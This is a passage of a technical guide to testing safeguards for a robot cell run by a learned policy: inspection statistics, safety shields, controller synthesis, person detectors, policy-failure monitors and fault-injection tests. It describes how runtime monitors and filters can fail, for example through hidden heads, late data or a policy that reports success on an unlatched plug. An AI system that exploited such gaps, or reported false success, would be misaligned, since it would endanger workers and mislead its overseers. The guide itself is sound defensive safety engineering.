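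Measuring the policy and the inspection separately takes far fewer trials. A 1% failure rate and a 5% miss rate together mean one escaped defect in 2,000 units. To show this rate directly, the tester would have to examine about 6,000 finished units with a near-perfect method and find no escapes. Tested separately, 299 insertions without a failure show that the policy fails less than 1% of the time, and 59 bad plugs, all rejected, show that the inspection misses less than 5%. The two tests need only 358 trials in total, but the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong can now be as high as 10%.

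The shortcut works only if the 59 plugs are badly seated in the same way as the ones the policy fails to insert. Plugs that a technician leaves half out of the socket are too easy to spot. The best plugs to use are the failed ones from the assembly trial, and the tester can add others that stop just short of the latch.

### Checks that don't rely on the policy

A good check measures something that the policy doesn't use to decide whether it has succeeded.

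| Check | What a good part does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion-force curve | The force rises as the latch bends, drops as it snaps in, and rises again when the plug reaches the end | A weak click that friction or wiggling hides |
| Pull test | The plug stays in place under a set pull | An unlatched plug that friction holds |
| Torque and angle | The screw reaches the target torque within the expected range of rotation | A screw of the wrong material or a cracked part underneath |
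| Electrical test | Current flows through every pin | An unlatched plug whose pins already touch |

The force curve is a good check for failure A because the policy checks only that the force has risen, while a latch usually also causes a brief drop. But a learned insertion can obscure that drop. Kernbach and colleagues added a small oscillation to the movement to reduce friction, and the wiggle that Xu and colleagues saw appeared only after further training. If the policy makes the final push, a normal curve may therefore look different after every retraining. It is better to let the policy find the socket and then use a scripted movement to push the plug fully in at a fixed speed. The resulting curves can be compared between units and should stay similar when the policy changes.

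The pull test is more direct because it checks whether the plug stays in, which is what the customer needs. The electrical test is useful for detecting bent pins but weak at detecting failure A, because an unlatched plug may still conduct perfectly.

Checking that a screw is properly fastened requires measuring both torque and angle. A screw that goes in crooked can jam and reach the target torque, so a torque check alone would pass it, but it will usually have turned too little. A screw in a stripped hole keeps turning without reaching the target torque.

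The robot trials provide almost no evidence on how well these checks work. Kernbach and colleagues left out the latch and the electrical contact, and in *Event2Reward* a human operator judged each insertion. An integrator therefore has to measure what share of bad plugs the check catches, using the actual plug and housing. If the check rejects all 50 unlatchable plugs from the hazard analysis, the integrator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of such plugs. Raising that figure to 99% would require the check to reject all 299 plugs in a larger test.

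Two checks are much better than one if they miss different defects. If the camera and the pull test each miss 5% of bad plugs independently, one bad plug in 400 will pass both. At ten bad plugs a day, that is one every 40 days on average. If both checks tend to miss the same bad plugs, the second adds much less, so the tester should put the same bad plugs through both and count how many pass both.

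The tester should also count good units that a check rejects. A false alarm rate of 1% means about ten good units a day for the worker to examine. The cell should move rejected units out of the arm's reach before the worker examines them, so that the worker doesn't have to lean in at the fixture.

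## Safeguards that act while the robot runs, and how to test them

Trials can't show that a learned policy will never move a screwdriver into someone's face, so the cell needs a safeguard that checks each movement during production. The most rigorous safeguards come with a proof that the arm stops before it can hit anyone. Such a safeguard could prevent failure B, the eye injury, as long as its sensors detect the worker's head. It can't prevent failure A, the unlatched plug, and may leave more plugs unlatched by interrupting insertions.

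### A simple layer around a complicated policy

In the usual design, a learned policy outputs a movement, and a separate program either passes it to the arm or replaces it with a stop. As in formal checking, engineers verify only this small program and assume the policy could output any movement.

This works only if the safeguard layer is independent of the policy. If both use the same camera, glare from a low sun could make the robot swing unusually and, at the same moment, keep the layer from detecting the worker. The example cell therefore needs a second sensor and separate hardware for the layer, with a performance level high enough for a hazard that could cause irreversible injury.

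### A safety filter, step by step

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a filter of this kind, which they call a safety shield. Their policy chooses a new target position for the arm's joints five times a second. The shield works much faster and repeats these steps every 4 milliseconds:

1. It plans the next 4 ms of movement towards the target, followed by hard braking along the same path until the arm is still.
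2. It takes the measured positions of the person's body parts and calculates everywhere each one could be before the arm has stopped. It assumes that no part moves faster than 2 m/s and adds the measurement error.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy in the same period.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the next 4 ms. If they do, the arm carries out the braking movement that passed the previous check.

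In symbols, *R*ᵢ is the space that part *i* of the arm can occupy, and *H*ⱼ is the space that body part *j* can occupy. A movement passes if *R*ᵢ ∩ *H*ⱼ = ∅ for every pair, at all times until the arm is still. The shield represents both kinds of space as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can quickly check capsules for overlap. One check takes about 0.5 ms.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. It then makes each movement only if the stop that would follow has been verified as safe, so it always has a safe stop available, whatever the policy commands next.

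In the example cell, an arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop could run at its full 250 mm/s only while the worker's head is at least 65 cm away. At shorter distances, the shield slows the arm but doesn't stop it. If the stopping time shrinks in proportion to the speed, the tip could still approach a face 10 cm away at about 38 mm/s, because it could stop before the worker reached it. That would break the rule that the tool mustn't move while a head is near, so the integrator has to add this rule to the filter separately.

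### Assumptions and cost

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. An arm on a table had to reach random positions while a virtual person, animated with recorded human motion, walked up and used a wrench. About 20% of runs without the shield included a dangerous collision, compared with none of the shielded runs. The arm reached its target in about 65% of runs with or without the shield. Another 10% of the shielded runs ended with the person walking into the stopped arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

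In a second test, the person blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy was still colliding in about a quarter of runs late in its training and didn't learn to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. The shield didn't reduce success in either test, but the arm only had to reach a position, not insert anything.

The proof depends on its assumptions, and each of them could fail in the example cell. The last assumption in the table applies only to a later version of the shield.

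| Assumption | How the example cell could break it |
|---|---|
| The sensors measure every relevant body part within a known error | The arm hides the worker's head from the camera |
| The measurements arrive within a known delay | A busy computer processes an image late |
| No body part moves faster than a set speed | The worker stumbles towards the fixture |
| The arm follows its planned path | Someone fits a heavier screwdriver without changing the settings |
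| The person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact | The worker bends down onto the tip |

### A filter that allows gentle contact

Stopping before every possible contact wastes a lot of time when people work close to the arm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called SARA shield that allows contact below an energy limit. It checks whether the arm could clamp a body part against the table or another part of the arm, and sets the limit accordingly. The limit also depends on the body part and the tool's shape. A movement passes if contact is impossible or the arm's energy is below the limit.

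To compare methods, they recorded six people doing five tasks, including stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far a robot arm working beside them would get along its path. The percentages are relative to an arm with no safeguard.

| Rule | Share of the path completed, blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% |
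| Stop at the last possible moment before contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm, the last two rules achieved 55.9% and 93.7%. The gain is large, but much of it isn't available to the example cell. SARA shield limits contact with a face to 0.11 J if the contact is free. If the face could be clamped, the limit is 0.11 J for a blunt tool, 0.05 J for a wedge and 0.02 J for an edge. The blow in failure B, at 0.125 J, exceeds all of these limits. To comply, the 4 kg arm would have to slow to about 235 mm/s for free contact and 100 mm/s for an edge that could clamp the face.

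None of these limits covers the eyes. If 1 mm² of the screwdriver's edge delivered 0.02 J to an eye, the energy per area would be 20,000 J/m², about the level at which half the eyes in the pooled projectile tests had a dislocated lens. Since the shield has a separate limit for each body part, an integrator could allow gentle contact with hands but set the limit for the head to zero. The filter would then go back to stopping the robot before contact whenever the head is close.

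Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts. No reading exceeded its limit. However, they entered the body part's position by hand, so the tests covered the calculation and the arm's response, but not whether the sensors would have found the person.

### A controller built from a hazard table

A filter decides whether one movement is safe. A cell also needs rules for what to do after it detects a hazard and when to resume work. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, generate these rules automatically. Their work belongs to CSI:Cobot, the project that also produced the SASSI simulation tests, and uses a spot-welding cell at a British company. They start with a table of hazards:

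| Hazard | Response | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Monitored stop | The operator has left |
| Operator enters the workbench while the robot is away | Power and force limiting if the robot brings a workpiece | The operator has left |
| Operator enters the safeguarded area while the robot or welder is active | Welder off, robot switches to speed and separation monitoring | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
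| Operator is close to the active welder while the robot is working | Welder off, monitored stop | The operator has left and someone has completed a reset |

Software turns the table into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the cell's possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each outcome. A controller assigns one action to each state. With three options in each of ten states, there are 59,049 possible controllers. The software searches for one that meets the safety requirements and does well on goals such as productivity and avoiding needless interruptions. The model can include a faulty range finder, so engineers can compare how likely an accident is under each controller when the sensor misses someone.

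This check covers the model. The integrator still has to show that the code in the real cell does the same thing.

For failure B, the last column of the table matters most, because the injury happens when a still arm starts moving again. Resuming work automatically once the worker has left is risky here, because if the arm hides the worker's bent head, the sensor's output may be the same as if the worker had walked away. This is another reason for the example cell to wait for a button press.

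Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a different approach, developed for Hitachi. A policy trained by reinforcement learning moves a workpiece with a simulated arm while a worker enters the area. An "AI Safety Envelope" surrounds the policy with protective, monitoring and checking measures, each chosen to counter a risk the engineers had identified in the policy.

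In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and the full set raised it more than any single measure. The envelope sometimes intervened when the policy would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS gives no percentages, so an integrator can't tell how many scenarios still ended in a collision. The result supports using several different measures together, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof or a published accident rate.

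### How reliably learned sensors find people

All of these safeguards depend on locating the person, and many research systems do this with a trained camera model. CSI:Cobot's detector scored at least 90% on AP75 in good light but was less accurate in the dark. AP75 is a strict accuracy score that counts a detection as correct only if the predicted outline overlaps the true one by at least 75%.

Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, connected a small cobot to a detector that finds people's heads in images from a camera 3.45 m above the floor. The arm ran at half speed if someone was between 800 and 1,550 mm from its base and stopped if they came closer. In a 900-frame video, the system correctly identified people as being in the stop zone 91.5% of the time and in the slow zone 81.9% of the time. False alarms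 were rare in both zones.

The detector misses 8.5% of people in the stop zone, and the cause of a miss often lasts beyond one frame. If the gripper covers a worker's head in one frame, it probably still covers it in the next. If misses were independent, the 8.5% would matter little, because the system would miss someone in three consecutive frames only about once in 1,600 times. A tracking program estimates the person's position when the detector fails, which helps with brief gaps but not with a head that stays hidden for an entire two-second look.

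Amaya-Mejía and colleagues also used too short a reaction time to calculate the 800 mm distance. They used 28.3 ms, but later measured 35.6 ms with one person in view and 53.5 ms with two. With two people, the stop zone should be about 5 cm larger. They started the clock when the vision system sent its message, so the time to capture and analyse the image must be added to these figures.

They also calculate that a person entering the stop zone could reach the robot's fully stretched arm in 86 ms, and they accept this because the arm reacts sooner. But the arm needs up to 400 ms to stop, so the person could still reach a moving tool. They say their programmed routine never stretches the arm that far. A learned policy might, unless a safety function limits its reach.

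A light curtain allows the arm to move only while its receiver detects an unbroken beam, so the arm stops if something blocks the beam or the beam fails. A camera could work similarly by looking for markers around the fixture and stopping the arm whenever one disappears. A worker's head would then stop the arm by covering a marker, even if the detector didn't recognise it as a head. The arm would sometimes cover markers too, so the integrator would need several cameras or have to accept many needless stops.

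### Head orientation

Some researchers want safeguards to account for where people are looking. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) calculates a hazard score between 0 and 1 from the distance to the robot, the robot's velocity and the direction of the person's head. The head-direction term is 1 − e^(−(θ/*c*)²), where θ is the sideways angle between the person's gaze and the tool and *c* sets how steeply the score rises. This term has twice the weight of the distance term and twice that of the velocity term. Katranis and colleagues tried the score on recorded handovers between a cobot and a person.

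The idea is sensible for a worker with their back to the arm but gives the wrong answer in failure B. There, the worker is looking straight at the plug, right beside the tool, so the head part is close to zero. With the tip moving directly at the face at 250 mm/s, the total is at most about 0.31, compared with about 0.81 if the worker were looking away. Below 250 mm/s, the usual threshold, the total is zero.

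Looking at the arm protects people only if they expect it to move, and this worker thinks it is stuck. If a worker in this cell faces the fixture during a pause, that is a good reason to hold the arm still.

### Detectors for a failing policy

Another kind of monitor watches the robot's policy instead of the person. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) defines failure detection for policies trained by imitation. The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. Each time the policy plans, the detector takes everything the policy has observed and done so far and outputs 1 for failure or 0 for no failure. Training a detector on failures is difficult in practice because a good policy produces few of them.

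The method in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) monitors whether the policy's behaviour is consistent and whether the task is progressing. In the example cell, an arm that plans to push the plug and then suddenly plans to swing away would be inconsistent, while one that pushes a jammed plug for ten seconds would be consistent but make no progress. Some other methods estimate the policy's uncertainty directly, but according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), these need a lot of computing and may not suit diffusion policies.

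Two error rates determine whether such a detector is useful. The miss rate is the share of failures that cause no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that cause one. Suppose 5 of the cell's 1,000 daily plugs don't latch. A detector that misses 10% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of good runs would catch four or five bad plugs a day and wrongly flag about 20 good ones, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. Workers may well start ignoring the alarms after a week.

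An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using only successful runs, for instance by choosing a threshold that flags 1% of them. Measuring the miss rate requires real failures, such as the bad plugs collected in the assembly trial.

Even a very good detector may miss failure A. Its only inputs are the policy's observations and actions, which are nearly the same for latched and unlatched plugs, so the cell still needs a pull test.

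The detector may be too slow for failure B. If the policy replans every 0.8 seconds and the detector checks it only then, the tool can travel 200 mm between checks. An alarm can also make things worse by prompting the worker to lean in and look. On each alarm, the cell should lock the arm with a safety function before signalling for help.

### Injecting faults

A safeguard that works in normal operation may still fail when a cable comes loose, so the tester has to cause faults deliberately, which is called fault injection. The tests use a dummy head, and a foam tip replaces the screwdriver.

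| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image | Feed the same camera frame to the safeguard repeatedly | The arm stops once the data are older than the allowed delay |
| Late data | Hold back position data by 50, 100 and 200 ms | The arm stops if the delay exceeds the assumed maximum |
| Hidden head | Place the dummy head behind the gripper or under a box lid | The arm stays still |
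| Missed person | Delete the head from the detector's output but keep the signal running | A second sensor stops the arm |
| Bad command | Replace the policy's output with a full-speed swing, an impossible joint position or an empty message | The safeguard rejects the command and the arm stops |
| Lost connection | Unplug the sensor, then reconnect it | The arm stops and doesn't restart by itself |

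The "missed person" test is the hardest to pass because the data look normal. A cell with only one sensor for detecting people will fail it. Late data are also dangerous. If a worker's head is moving at 1.6 m/s, an unnoticed delay of 100 ms makes the safeguard's calculation of its position wrong by 16 cm.

The tester should measure the gap between the tip and the dummy head after the arm stops. A log showing that the safeguard sent a stop command isn't enough, since the arm may have hit the head while braking. The tester should also trigger each fault at several moments in the cycle, especially at the end of a pause, just before a retry. Testing six faults at ten moments, five times each, takes 300 runs, or a little over seven hours at 86 seconds per cycle.

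The sensors also need testing under ordinary but difficult conditions, without an injected fault. A table of failure modes from PEROSH (2025), a network of European occupational safety institutes, includes a driverless vehicle that is worse at detecting dark objects because its training images weren't varied enough. The University of Lincoln's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) tests detection of people at 100 to 1,000 lux, wearing light, dark and high-visibility clothing, with and without a tray or box in their hands.

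That procedure is for a robot that drives along a path, so an integrator has to adapt it. Its dummies stand 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, while the worker in failure B is bent over. Its moving obstacles enter the path five seconds before the robot arrives, but the arm in failure B pauses for only two seconds. The example cell needs a test in which a dummy bends over the fixture during that pause, repeated with different hair, hoods and safety glasses.

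The tester has to repeat these tests whenever someone retrains the detector that finds people.

### After a correct stop

Thumm and Althoff count a person walking into the stopped arm as a safe collision. This is reasonable for a blunt arm but not for a bare screwdriver. A 4.5 kg head moving at 0.5 m/s has about 0.56 J of kinetic energy, 4.5 times as much as the arm in failure B, and the filter cannot reduce this energy because the arm is already still. A stop can also leave a worker's cheek trapped between the tool and the housing. The cell therefore still needs the blunt sleeve over the tip and a way to push or release the arm by hand.

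If the filter stops the arm during the final push, it may also leave the plug far enough in to look finished. When the arm resumes, the policy may then output "success" without pushing again. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the distance between the arm and the person.

The number of interruptions matters for the same reason. If the filter stops the arm during 5% of insertions, 50 units a day have an interrupted push. Assembly trials should run with the filter on and a person or moving dummy at the fixture, because a success rate measured in an empty cell leaves these units out. In production, the cell should mark each interrupted unit and either pull-test or reject it, even if the policy outputs "success".
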